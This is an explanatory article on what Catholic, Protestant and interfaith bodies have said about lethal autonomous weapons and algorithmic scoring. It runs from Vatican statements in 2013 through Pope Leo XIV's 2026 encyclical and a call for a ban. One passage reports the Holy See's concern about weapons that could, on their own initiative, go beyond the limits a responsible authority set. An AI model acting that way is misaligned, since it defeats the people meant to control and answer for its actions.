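# What Religious Leaders Say About AI Weapons and Human Control of Algorithmic Decisions

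## Which weapons and algorithms are at issue, and who speaks for a religion?

Since the early 2010s, popes, church assemblies, rabbis, Muslim scholars and Buddhist organisations have taken public positions on autonomous weapon systems and on algorithmic ranking and scoring. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Algorithmic ranking and scoring is the automated grading of people or content that lenders, employers, welfare offices, parole boards and social media companies use. The most prominent recent religious text on artificial intelligence is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal papal letter) that Pope Leo XIV presented in May 2026.

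Both uses raise the question of delegation, which means letting a system's output settle a decision that a person would otherwise make and answer for. Systems differ considerably in how much of the decision they take over, but public debate often treats drones, targeting software and autonomous weapons as one category. Comparing how the same strike would be carried out with each shows how they differ.

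### One strike, three systems

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck that carries rockets for an armed group.

If an armed force attacks a truck with a remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper, people carry out every step of the attack. *Cleared hot*, an undated US Air Force account by Thompson, describes the sequence. A pilot and a sensor operator in a cockpit in the United States watch the truck and report it to a controller who works with the troops on the ground. The ground commander consults a specialist who estimates the likely harm to civilians and a military lawyer who checks the strike against the law of armed conflict. The request then goes to the first one-star general in the chain of command. If approval comes, the controller briefs the crew, the pilot squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator keeps a laser on the truck to guide the missile in. The controller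 can call off the attack before the missile is released, and the sensor operator can still steer it towards empty ground afterwards. The whole process takes between a few minutes and several hours.

Thompson wrote for the Air Force's public affairs office and describes how the procedure should work. But an article in The Conversation on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani also says that Reapers do not pick their victims and that a human operator launches the attack. People object to drone strikes for reasons other than delegation to machines, such as the distance between crew and victim.

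Software could instead find the truck. A decision-support system recommends targets or choices to a person, who formally decides. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Such systems can be used in any phase, though they think use in setting objectives is still mostly an aspiration. The system might compare the truck driver's daily movements with those of people already under suspicion, add him to a list of suggested targets and propose a munition. An analyst then accepts or rejects the entry. If the analyst accepts it, the steps for approving and firing can be exactly the same as in the drone strike.

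Formally, then, people still perform every act they did before. But the commander is looking at this truck because the software flagged it, and may never see the vehicles it filtered out. Blanchard and Bruun call the resulting risk indirect, since a false identification harms no one until a person believes it and acts on it. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can reduce the person to a "passive approver". They cite reports that an Israeli system named "Where's Daddy?" uses phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen reaches a given place. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, told the United Nations that the humans using such a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

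With an autonomous weapon, nobody picks this particular truck. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon carries a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A commander decides where and for how long to use the weapon, and someone activates it. When its sensors register an object that fits the profile, it attacks. People still make decisions, but only general ones in advance, so the user cannot know beforehand who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and the whole period, allowing for foreseeable changes. That judgement must cover, for example, a farmer who drives a similar truck down the same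 road an hour later.

The US Defense Department's terms for the human role in operating a weapon recur throughout the debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines them. With a human "in the loop", an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets; this includes "fire and forget" missiles that home in by themselves on a target a person chose. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. US policy does not prohibit this last kind, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that an officer can meet that standard by assessing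 the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) acknowledges in *What are LAWS?* that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. According to Sari (2026), most of the competing definitions are based on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. This test does not require artificial intelligence, so a landmine meets it. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but the American directive excludes them. Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends partly on the definition. The ICRC says they are already used, mainly against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always under live supervision. It is alarmed that those limits on place and target are loosening. The Congressional Research Service, which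 has a narrower class of weapon in mind, describes them as not yet in widespread development.

A piece of equipment can also belong to more than one category. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires itself. Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area with a warhead on board, can rely on either an operator or their own sensors to find the target. A rule about autonomous weapons therefore has to govern how an army uses such equipment as well as what it buys.

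### From data to score to decision

Civilian scoring starts from records. When a woman applies for a loan, for example, the bank has data on the incomes, debts and missed payments of thousands of earlier borrowers, and on whether each of them repaid. A statistical model works out which of these facts tended to go with default, then uses the applicant's details to estimate her chance of defaulting, say 8%. That figure describes people who resemble her in the recorded respects. About 92 in a hundred such people would repay, but the estimate doesn't show whether she is one of them. The bank also sets a cut-off. If it lends only to applicants whose estimated risk is below 5%, it will turn her down.

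People at the bank chose what to predict, which records to use and where to set the cut-off. Whether anyone decides about *her* depends on the last step. If a loan officer reads the score alongside her file and can ask about the missed payments and overrule the score, it works as decision support. If the software sends the refusal by itself, the first person to consider her case is whoever handles her complaint, if she makes one. Some arrangements fall between these two. An officer who has two minutes for each file and must justify in writing every departure from the score will probably not overrule it often.

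Hiring software can divide a decision between a person and a program. If it ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the recruiter chooses among those 20, and the software alone rejects the other 380. In parole cases, a board or judge usually weighs a risk score alongside other evidence. A welfare agency may use a fraud score to open an inquiry or, more drastically, to stop a payment. Of these examples, news feeds involve people least in individual decisions. Software orders the posts for each user, and employees set the general aim, such as keeping people on the site, without approving any particular ordering.

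A bank's algorithmic decision resembles a target profile because in both cases a general description determines what happens to an individual. The stakes differ, and so do the remedies, since a bank can reverse a refusal on appeal.

### What binds whom

Religious statements on these systems range from papal teaching to letters that anyone may sign, and news reports seldom distinguish between them.

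| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope | Catholics, who owe it serious assent |
| Vatican department's note | An office of the Holy See, the Church's central government | Catholics, with less weight than an encyclical |
| Diplomatic statement | The Holy See's delegates | No believer; it states the Holy See's policy |
| Synod motion | The governing assembly of one church | At most that church's own institutions |
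| Council of churches' statement | Representatives of many churches | No member church that has not adopted it |
| Responsum | A rabbi or rabbinic committee | Varies by movement; often the person who asked |
| Fatwa | A Muslim jurist or council of jurists | Usually no one by law; some believers by allegiance |
| Open letter | Its signatories | The signatories, by their word alone |

The Catholic Church has the clearest ranking of its statements by authority. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that Catholics owe the pope's teaching a religious submission of mind and will even when he does not claim infallibility, and encyclicals are among the weightiest documents in which he teaches this way. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* refers to the "authoritative teaching" of *Magnifica Humanitas*. But not every sentence in an encyclical has equal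 force. Catholic theology separates moral principles from judgements about how to apply them, and the American bishops, in their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, accepted that Catholics could differ in good conscience about the applications. A Catholic officer who thinks a particular treaty unworkable is therefore disagreeing about an application, while one who denies that killing requires a responsible person is rejecting a principle. A note from a Vatican department shares in the pope's teaching authority when he expressly approves it. A speech by a Vatican diplomat applies that teaching to a negotiation and creates no new doctrine.

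Protestant and Orthodox churches have no equivalent of the pope. The Church of England's General Synod can make church law, but it uses ordinary motions to state an opinion or ask someone to act, and a parishioner who disagrees with one breaks no rule. The World Council of Churches has about 350 Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox members, but the Catholic Church is not one of them. The Council cannot legislate for its members, and under its own rules its public statements have only the authority of their truth and wisdom. Such a statement is good evidence of what church representatives could agree on, but much weaker evidence of what churchgoers believe.

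A responsum is an answer to a question of Jewish law, argued from the Talmud and earlier rulings. In Orthodox practice, a person who asks a rabbi a question is expected to follow the answer, and the ruling gains wider authority only as other rabbis come to respect it. The Conservative movement's law committee can approve conflicting responsa on the same question and let the local rabbi choose between them. Reform responsa are advisory. The Muslim counterpart is the fatwa. Despite its reputation in the West, a fatwa is normally an opinion, unlike a judge's ruling, which the state enforces. A Sunni Muslim who doubts one jurist's answer may ask another. Lay believers in Twelver Shiism, the largest Shia branch, are more tightly bound because they choose a senior jurist and follow his rulings.

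Judaism, Sunni Islam, Buddhism, Hinduism and Protestantism each lack an office that could adopt a position for the whole tradition. "The Buddhist position" on autonomous weapons may be that of one organisation, such as Soka Gakkai International, the global arm of a lay movement with Japanese roots, which cannot speak for a Thai monastery or a Tibetan lama. It may also be one scholar's argument from something most schools share, such as the precept against killing, from which another scholar may reach a different conclusion. The phrase is best justified when authorities who have no power over one another reach the same conclusion separately. A joint declaration is weaker evidence of such agreement than it looks, because its organisers choose whom to invite, and the silence of other leaders does not show that they agree.

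### The treaty forum and the campaign

Much of the religious advocacy on weapons addresses one treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties meet in Geneva. States adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes a general framework with five protocols, each on a type of weapon or its remnants, and any party may propose another. The 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, a precedent that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. UNODA lists 128 parties, including the Holy See, which participates as states do. The parties decide by consensus, so one formal objection defeats a proposal. That rule keeps the major military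 powers in the talks but also lets them block the other parties. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The main pressure group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Representatives of seven of them founded it in New York in October 2012, and it launched publicly in London the following April. Stop Killer Robots' *Our campaign and call to action* (2013) called for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, with "meaningful human control" over any use of force. The campaign also opposes "digital dehumanisation", its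 term for reducing people to data points used to make automated decisions, so its concerns include policing, border control and civilian scoring. It has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries. Most are secular, but religious groups have belonged from the start. IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation with Catholic and Protestant roots, sat on the first steering committee. Now called PAX, it remains on the committee, which also includes Soka Gakkai International. The Stop Killer Robots membership list also includes two Australian Quaker bodies, Pax Christi Northern California and Canadian Unitarians for Social Justice.

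## What has the Catholic Church said about autonomous weapons?

The Holy See raised autonomous weapons at the CCW in November 2013. Its central claim, that only a person may decide to kill a person, has hardly changed since, but its requests to governments have changed more. At various times its representatives have asked for a moratorium, which would halt work on the weapons while states negotiate, for a permanent ban, and for strict rules on military uses of artificial intelligence in general. These measures are compatible, but they differ in how long they would last and in whether they cover building a weapon or only using it.

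### The Geneva statements, 2013 to 2021

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who then represented the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, spoke mostly about armed drones in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (Tomasi, 2013). He objected that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgements over life and death, and he supported a proposal that states begin discussing them, but he did not ask for a ban. On drones, he argued that even a person who controls the weapon needs training, good information and "reasonable and sufficient time" to reach a sound ethical decision, and that drone operators did not necessarily have these. His remarks on drones mattered more for later teaching, as Leo XIV's encyclical, published more than twelve years later, also treats time for judgement as a criterion.

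By May 2014, when the CCW held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, Tomasi had a fuller argument. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives the text. He imagined a weapon programmed to comply with the laws of war, one that could tell combatants from civilians and weigh civilian suffering against military gain. He said this would still not be enough, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision to kill, and nobody can program compassion or insight. He also cited studies of soldiers' experiences suggesting that people are averse to killing, and said this aversion sometimes shows itself as mercy.

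Tomasi also objected to the weapons' consequences. He argued that going to war is politically easier for a government that risks none of its own soldiers, and that once large states have built the weapons, others will copy them. He also said that when an autonomous weapon breaks the law, an "accountability vacuum" makes it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently to account.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) listed the Holy See with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan as the five states that explicitly called for a ban at that meeting. Tomasi did not use the word "ban" in his speech of 13 May, but he urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had done with blinding lasers. The laser protocol was a pre-emptive ban, so the campaign's reading is fair, but "explicitly" is too strong unless the delegation went further in another session. The Holy See (2014) returned to armed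 drones that November, telling the CCW that a mandate on autonomous weapons did not excuse it from discussing drones as well.

In April 2015, the Holy See's mission in Geneva explicitly proposed prohibiting lethal systems that could escape effective human control, meaning systems that might, on their own initiative, go beyond the limits a responsible authority had set. The mission was thinking of machines that can "innovate" by learning or by rewriting their own instructions, a narrower class of weapon than most people now have in mind. The proposal was part of a long paper on ethics, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2021) reprint in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Vatican Radio (2015) reported that Tomasi took the same position in his address to that year's meeting.

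A munition that searches one square kilometre for two hours and attacks any tank of a given model would be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it selects its own target. It might still have remained legal under the 2015 proposal, because it cannot alter its orders and so does not innovate. But the same paper also required "absolute human supervision" of anything lethal, and nobody supervises this munition once it is in the air. The mission does not seem to have settled whether such a weapon would be acceptable. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, both from the mission, wrote in their editorial for the collection that they did not oppose weapons that remain under a human agent's supervision.

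The 2015 paper also contains the most developed philosophy in the diplomatic record. It relies on prudence, which Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood as the virtue of applying general knowledge to a particular situation. A good judge sometimes has to break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a machine to break its own rules for the right reasons. The paper differs from Tomasi's speech of the year before on the question of responsibility. It holds that the authority who sends out the machine always remains responsible, on the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The danger is that this authority will blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications, and that its responsibility will be hard to prove.

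By April 2016 the Holy See had written a working paper for the CCW titled *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The mission timed it for a possible decision at that December's review conference, according to the speech printed in the Holy See's *Permanent Observer* (2016). Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who had succeeded Tomasi, continued to call for a prohibition. In November 2018 he told the CCW's parties that they had "an imperative duty to act promptly", before the weapons became part of ordinary warfare, according to Catholic Online's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018).

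McIntyre, writing for Catholic News Service, reports that Jurkovič asked in another speech how such weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, part of the law of war since 1899, under which those principles protect people even where no treaty applies. By quoting it, Jurkovič gave a moral objection some basis in existing law.

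In August 2021 the mission raised a practical concern about swarms of small "kamikaze" drones. It warned that without direct human supervision, a hidden bias could lead them to the wrong targets, and that the risk to civilians would be high in cities (Catholic Review, 2021). This argument is easier for governments to accept than Tomasi's, but it is also easier to rebut, because an engineer can promise to reduce the error rate. In December the Holy See said it was disappointed with how little the expert group had achieved. It pressed states to work harder for a legally binding instrument, according to *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021).

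### Francis at the G7 and *Antiqua et nova*

On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders at their summit in Italy that it was urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use" (the Vatican's English version, quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). The National Catholic Reporter's *Pope to G7* adds that he wanted this to start with a concrete commitment to introduce greater human control. He also said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", a sentence Catholic officials have repeated ever since.

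Vatican diplomats had been asking arms-control delegates for a prohibition for years, but now a pope was making the demand in person to heads of government. He also tied it to a broader principle, that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make. This principle applies to civilian software as well as to weapons, which are the gravest case.

Read strictly, Francis's appeal was for a ban on use and only a reconsideration of development. A state could build and store autonomous weapons for years without breaking such a ban. Two months later Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then the Holy See's observer in Geneva, went further. He asked the CCW's expert group for a binding treaty and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on both development and use, according to Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal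 A.I* (2024). Catholic News Agency (2024) quotes him calling the treaty a matter of "the utmost urgency". Because the moratorium was meant as a stopgap, later Vatican speakers who mention only a moratorium haven't necessarily given up on a ban.

According to The Catholic Herald (2025), Balestrero also distinguished a "choice" from a "decision". A program can make a choice by picking one of several options. A decision is a human act that involves weighing ethical considerations, such as the dignity of the person affected. The Church can therefore accept that machines select targets, perhaps very accurately, while denying that they make decisions.

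The position became part of formal Church teaching in January 2025. De La Rochefoucauld had remarked when introducing the Geneva papers that Catholic social teaching had not yet dealt specifically with these weapons. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, devotes six paragraphs to warfare. Francis approved the note on 14 January and ordered its publication, so it shares in his teaching authority.

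The note defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems "capable of identifying and striking targets without direct human intervention". This is much wider than the mission's 2015 definition, so it now covers the tank-hunting munition, whether or not that munition can innovate. The departments repeat Francis's call to reconsider developing these weapons and to prohibit their use. They ask for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for all other military AI, but do not say what that scrutiny should examine.

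The departments added an argument from just war theory, which permits war only as a last resort. They wrote that autonomous weapons weaken that restraint by making war more viable. They took seriously some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten the survival of humanity, but considered its misuse by people with malicious intentions a more pressing concern. Near the end of the note, they insisted that only a human person can be morally responsible.

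Vatican diplomats also backed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's recommendation that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The Holy See "strongly" welcomed the idea in New York in 2024, and the Holy See (2025) urged every member state to support it. Between those two statements, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, asked the Security Council for a moratorium, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. The 2025 statement describes the weapons as ones that "operate without meaningful human control". This is looser than "without direct human intervention", which the Holy See has also used, because a government can say that a weapon attacking on its own is still under meaningful control if a commander has limited where and when it operates.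 The Holy See has not explained how the two phrases relate.

### Two speeches in early 2026

In February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho, who handles multilateral diplomacy at the Vatican's Secretariat of State, spoke at the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference meets in Geneva, as the CCW does, but is a separate body, and its members include all the nuclear-armed states. Pacho told them that years of stalemate had deprived the Conference of its purpose, which is to negotiate treaties. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), he then asked states to establish a moratorium on the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "immediately". His appeal came a month after the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, circulated a strategy for bringing AI and autonomy into military planning faster.

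Pacho said that when autonomous weapons do the fighting, nobody exercises the "unique human capacity for moral judgment" and nobody feels responsible for the result. Tomasi had made a similar appeal to "our unique capacity for moral reasoning" in 2014. More unusually, Pacho urged the conference to look for ways to verify how countries use emerging weapons, according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Holy See* (2026), a Catholic site's repost of the Vatican News report. Verification would be a problem for any treaty, since a software change can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

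Leo XIV spoke about AI in war at La Sapienza, Rome's largest university, on 14 May 2026. *Pope Leo warns against AI in war* (McLellan, 2026) reports that he said Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran show the "inhuman evolution" of the relationship between war and new technologies, and that he warned of a "spiral of annihilation". He asked for vigilance over AI systems, so that they "do not remove responsibility from human choices".

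Leo was talking about wars in progress, while Tomasi and his successors had mostly warned about future weapons. His words also applied to more than autonomous weapons, because software that only recommends targets can weaken an officer's sense of responsibility if the officer comes to think the machine has already made the judgment. Leo proposed no treaty, moratorium or ban that day. He told his audience of students and academics that study, research and investment should serve life instead of rearmament, noting that European defence spending had risen by 14% in 2025.

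### What *Magnifica Humanitas* requires

Leo signed the encyclical the next day. Its main passage on AI weapons runs from paragraph 197 to 200. In paragraph 192 he argues that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are better tools than force for resolving conflicts, so the later passage sets limits on a use of force he would rather see end. He wants "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on the development and use of AI in warfare. This wording is close to that of *Antiqua et nova*, but Leo also provides criteria, while the earlier note asked only for scrutiny.

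Leo names three criteria, apart from a paragraph on so-called artificial moral agents. The first is personal responsibility, which means that an identifiable human being, rather than "the system" or "the army", must answer for the use of force. The second is time for moral judgement. Commanders value AI because it speeds up the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, but a person who has only seconds to react can do little more than confirm what the screen shows. The third is the protection of civilians. An attack can fail this criterion even when a responsible person has thought about it at length.

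Paragraph 200 turns these criteria into requirements for armies and states. According to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' guide to the encyclical, military decisions must be traceable to a human person through a clear chain of responsibility, and nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes. The international community must also build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

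Traceability also covers decisions made before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo as wanting responsibility "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design and develop a system to those who use it and rely on it for decisions. An engineer who knows that a classifier confuses water tankers with fuel trucks, and ships it anyway, therefore bears part of the blame for what happens later. This answers the concern raised in the 2015 paper about commanders who hide behind technical faults, because someone would be responsible for the fault too. If blame is divided among fifty people, none of them may feel responsible, and the demand for a clear chain of responsibility makes sense as a guard against that.

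Leo rules out delegating "the decision to use lethal force" to "opaque or automated processes". The "or" means that the rule covers automated processes even if engineers can explain every step, and opaque ones even if a person formally approves the result. A person who approves a target without being able to find out why the software picked it has, in effect, let the software decide. Leo thus extends the rule from autonomous weapons to some decision-support systems, which the Holy See's requests for a ban had not covered.

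He then says that "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" must replace delegation. "Effective" presumably means that the person can change the outcome. "Self-aware" is an odd adjective for control, but it probably means that the person knows they are making a decision about someone's life, and not merely working through a list of cases.

Whether this amounts to a ban or to regulation depends on the weapon. Together, the rule on delegation and the definition in *Antiqua et nova* imply that using a lethal autonomous weapon is always wrong. Leo sets conditions for other military AI. The legal side is less definite, because the international framework in paragraph 200 could be a prohibition, a set of regulations or both. Human Rights Watch, which belongs to the campaign for a treaty, used "strict regulation" in its headline.

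### The requirements applied to one system

An army hunting mobile rocket launchers around a town might use software that combines drone video, intercepted radio signals and vehicle movement records to score each suspected launcher. An officer approves or rejects each suggested target during an eight-hour shift. If she approves, an armed drone flies to the spot, and an operator can call it off until the last moment. Whether this system meets Leo's standards depends almost entirely on how the army sets it up.

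| How the army uses the system | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The officer receives 20 suggestions a shift, each with the images and signals behind it, and the log records her name and her grounds | Passes | She has 24 minutes for each, can understand the evidence and answers for the result |
| She receives 480 suggestions a shift | Fails | One minute each leaves no room for moral judgement, although she approves every strike |
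| The software shows a score of 0.87 and nobody can reconstruct why | Fails | The process is opaque; the log shows who approved, but not on what grounds |
| When jamming cuts the link, the drone attacks whatever matches the profile of a launcher | Fails | An automated process settles whom to kill |
| When jamming cuts the link, the drone flies home | Passes | No attack goes ahead without a person in control |
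| The officer studies a launcher beside a crowded clinic for an hour and orders a strike that will kill dozens of patients | Fails | Careful human control does not make up for the failure to protect civilians |

An army lawyer would probably contest the case of the jammed drone that attacks by itself. The lawyer might say that the officer made the decision to use lethal force when she launched the drone, because she knew that jamming was likely and accepted it. American policy allows this reasoning, since it treats a considered decision to deploy a weapon as an exercise of human judgement. But the argument works only if "the decision to use lethal force" means the decision to launch, rather than the decision to strike this vehicle with these people in it. The definition in *Antiqua et nova* favours the second, stricter reading, because it concerns how a weapon identifies and strikes its targets,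 which happens after launch.

The time criterion has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't specify how many minutes are enough. Twenty-four minutes is better than one, but an army that allows five could claim to comply. Taking time can also conflict with protecting civilians. If a launcher is about to fire on the town, an officer who thinks for 24 minutes may act too late to stop the rockets. The rule on delegation resolves part of this conflict. She may decide as fast as the emergency requires, and she must answer for the decision, but she may not hand it to the drone on the grounds that the drone is faster. An army that faces such emergencies all day would have to add officers or accept fewer strikes.

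No army can meet the requirement for an international framework by itself. A country could run its launcher-hunting system flawlessly, but without agreed limits its rivals would still have strong reasons to let their drones attack autonomously.

### What Leo means by "disarming" AI

The widely reported statement that artificial intelligence must be "disarmed" appears in paragraph 110, long before the passage on war, and covers far more than weapons. In his speech of 25 May, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said he deliberately chose a strong word because the moment needs words that attract attention and awaken consciences. He said that to disarm AI is to free it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

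Leo said two kinds of report had led him to this conviction. Some described increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically impossible to govern effectively. Others described algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security based on biased data. In Leo's sense of the word, a benefits office that runs such an algorithm also needs to "disarm" its AI, because the AI gives some people power over others who cannot contest it.

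Leo compared disarming AI with nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked. The comparison helps show that disarming AI doesn't mean abolishing it. The Church wants states to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually, but it does not ask them to give up nuclear physics, and Leo said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone and the common good. Armies would not have to give up AI altogether either, since the requirements in paragraph 200 would then be pointless. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because inspectors can verify nuclear disarmament by counting warheads but have no similar way to check for "logics of domination". A government could praise the disarming of AI in this broad sense while still building autonomous weapons.

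"Disarming, however, is not enough," Leo told his audience. "We must build." His model was the biblical Nehemiah, who gathered a discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem, each doing a part. Applied to AI, this means that those who design the systems and those who live with the consequences should work out together what the systems are for.

### The call for a ban in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, a month before a CCW review conference in Geneva, Leo addressed a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for bioethics. He said that some decisions must never be delegated, and he settled the question of what form the law should take, which paragraph 200 had left open. In the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Leo XIV (2026) encouraged the states to take concrete steps towards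 a ban ("il bando") on lethal autonomous weapons. Francis had used the same word, but he had asked for a ban on the weapons' use, a distinction Leo did not make.

He also expanded the list of decisions that people must make themselves, which now included those about human life, freedom and the use of force. His examples were a name on a list of suspects and an entry in a border-control database. He said that a person in such a file risks becoming a mere piece of data, and gave this as the reason AI must be "disarmed". The same short paragraph therefore contains both the broad sense of the word and the specific demand about weapons.

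The published Italian and English versions of the address differ in how they describe the human role. In the Italian, these decisions must remain subject to "controllo umano" that is effective, informed and responsible. The English text, quoted in Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, uses "human oversight". "Controllo" can mean either control or checking. In English, "oversight" is usually weaker than "control", since a supervisor can oversee a process that somebody or something else runs. The encyclical's English text uses "control". The October address's English wording would be more convenient for a diplomat who wanted to defend a weapon that attacks by itself while an operator watches, though nothing else in the address suggests that Leo meant to relax the standard.

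The October speech, given to a conference, contains the plainest papal request for a ban, but it also has less authority in the Church than the encyclical. The encyclical is the most authoritative document and contains the moral rule against delegating lethal force.

Finally, Leo said that many of the ethical principles are already known. He said perhaps the most urgent challenge is that the world lacks institutions able to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for those who suffer harm.

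## What have other churches and interfaith coalitions said about autonomous weapons?

The World Council of Churches asked for a ban on autonomous weapons before the Holy See did. Its assembly met in Busan, South Korea, in early November 2013, days before Tomasi first raised the subject at the CCW. According to the Council's *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*, the assembly recommended that governments support a pre-emptive ban on drones and other robotic weapons that strike targets "without human intervention when operating in fully autonomous mode". The assembly, made up of delegates from the member churches, is the Council's highest body, so its recommendation has more standing than later statements by the Council's staff.

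Few individual churches have issued their own statements on autonomous weapons. Protestants, Anglicans and Orthodox Christians have mostly spoken about these weapons through coalitions, usually with Catholic peace groups as partners.

### The declaration of 2014

On 13 November 2014, PAX and Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement, launched the first interfaith text at the CCW, the *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. PAX (2014) counted more than 70 religious leaders, representatives and organisations among the signatories, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu. They called on governments to work towards a ban on developing, producing and using these weapons, which they defined as machines that can select and engage targets without human intervention.

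The declaration makes its religious argument in one sentence, which calls robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and "the sacredness of life". Its other arguments were also the secular campaign's. It says that the weapons would fail to tell civilians from combatants and that leaders would go to war more easily if machines took the risks. It also claims that the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander "cannot be held legally responsible" for crimes the weapon commits. Five months later the Holy See's mission took nearly the opposite view, that whoever sends out the machine always remains responsible. The declaration overstates the law, because a commander who knowingly releases an indiscriminate weapon over a town commits a crime, however the weapon picks its targets.

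The signatories kept the declaration open, and by 12 May 2015 the list in PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) had grown to just over 100 people and about 45 organisations, including 17 national sections of Pax Christi. The list is somewhat less interfaith than the title suggests. Apart from two Unitarian Universalists, the only individuals who are evidently not Christian are a Buddhist monk from Geneva, a rabbi from The Hague and the head of a Muslim foundation in London. The Christian signatories range from the Catholic patriarch of Jerusalem to Quakers in New Zealand. The Lutheran World Federation and the national councils of churches in India and the United States signed as organisations. Antje Jackelén, then Archbishop of Uppsala and leader of the Church of Sweden, signed in her own name, which did not commit her church.

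### From one ban to two demands

The World Council of Churches, Pax Christi Northern California and Soka Gakkai International issued the next statement (Ekklesia, 2021) on 4 February 2021, the first International Day of Human Fraternity. Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) describes it as joint work in support of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

In the World Council of Churches' *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity* (2021), the three bodies again called for a "preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons", but they also asked states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, a phrase absent from the 2014 declaration. They warned that police forces and border guards could use the weapons too, and that machine learning tends to repeat existing biases at the expense of vulnerable people. They wrote that nobody should reduce a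 human person to "a set of numbers", and that meeting human suffering face to face keeps some humanity in warfare. That last point may be true, but it applies equally to artillery and long-range missiles.

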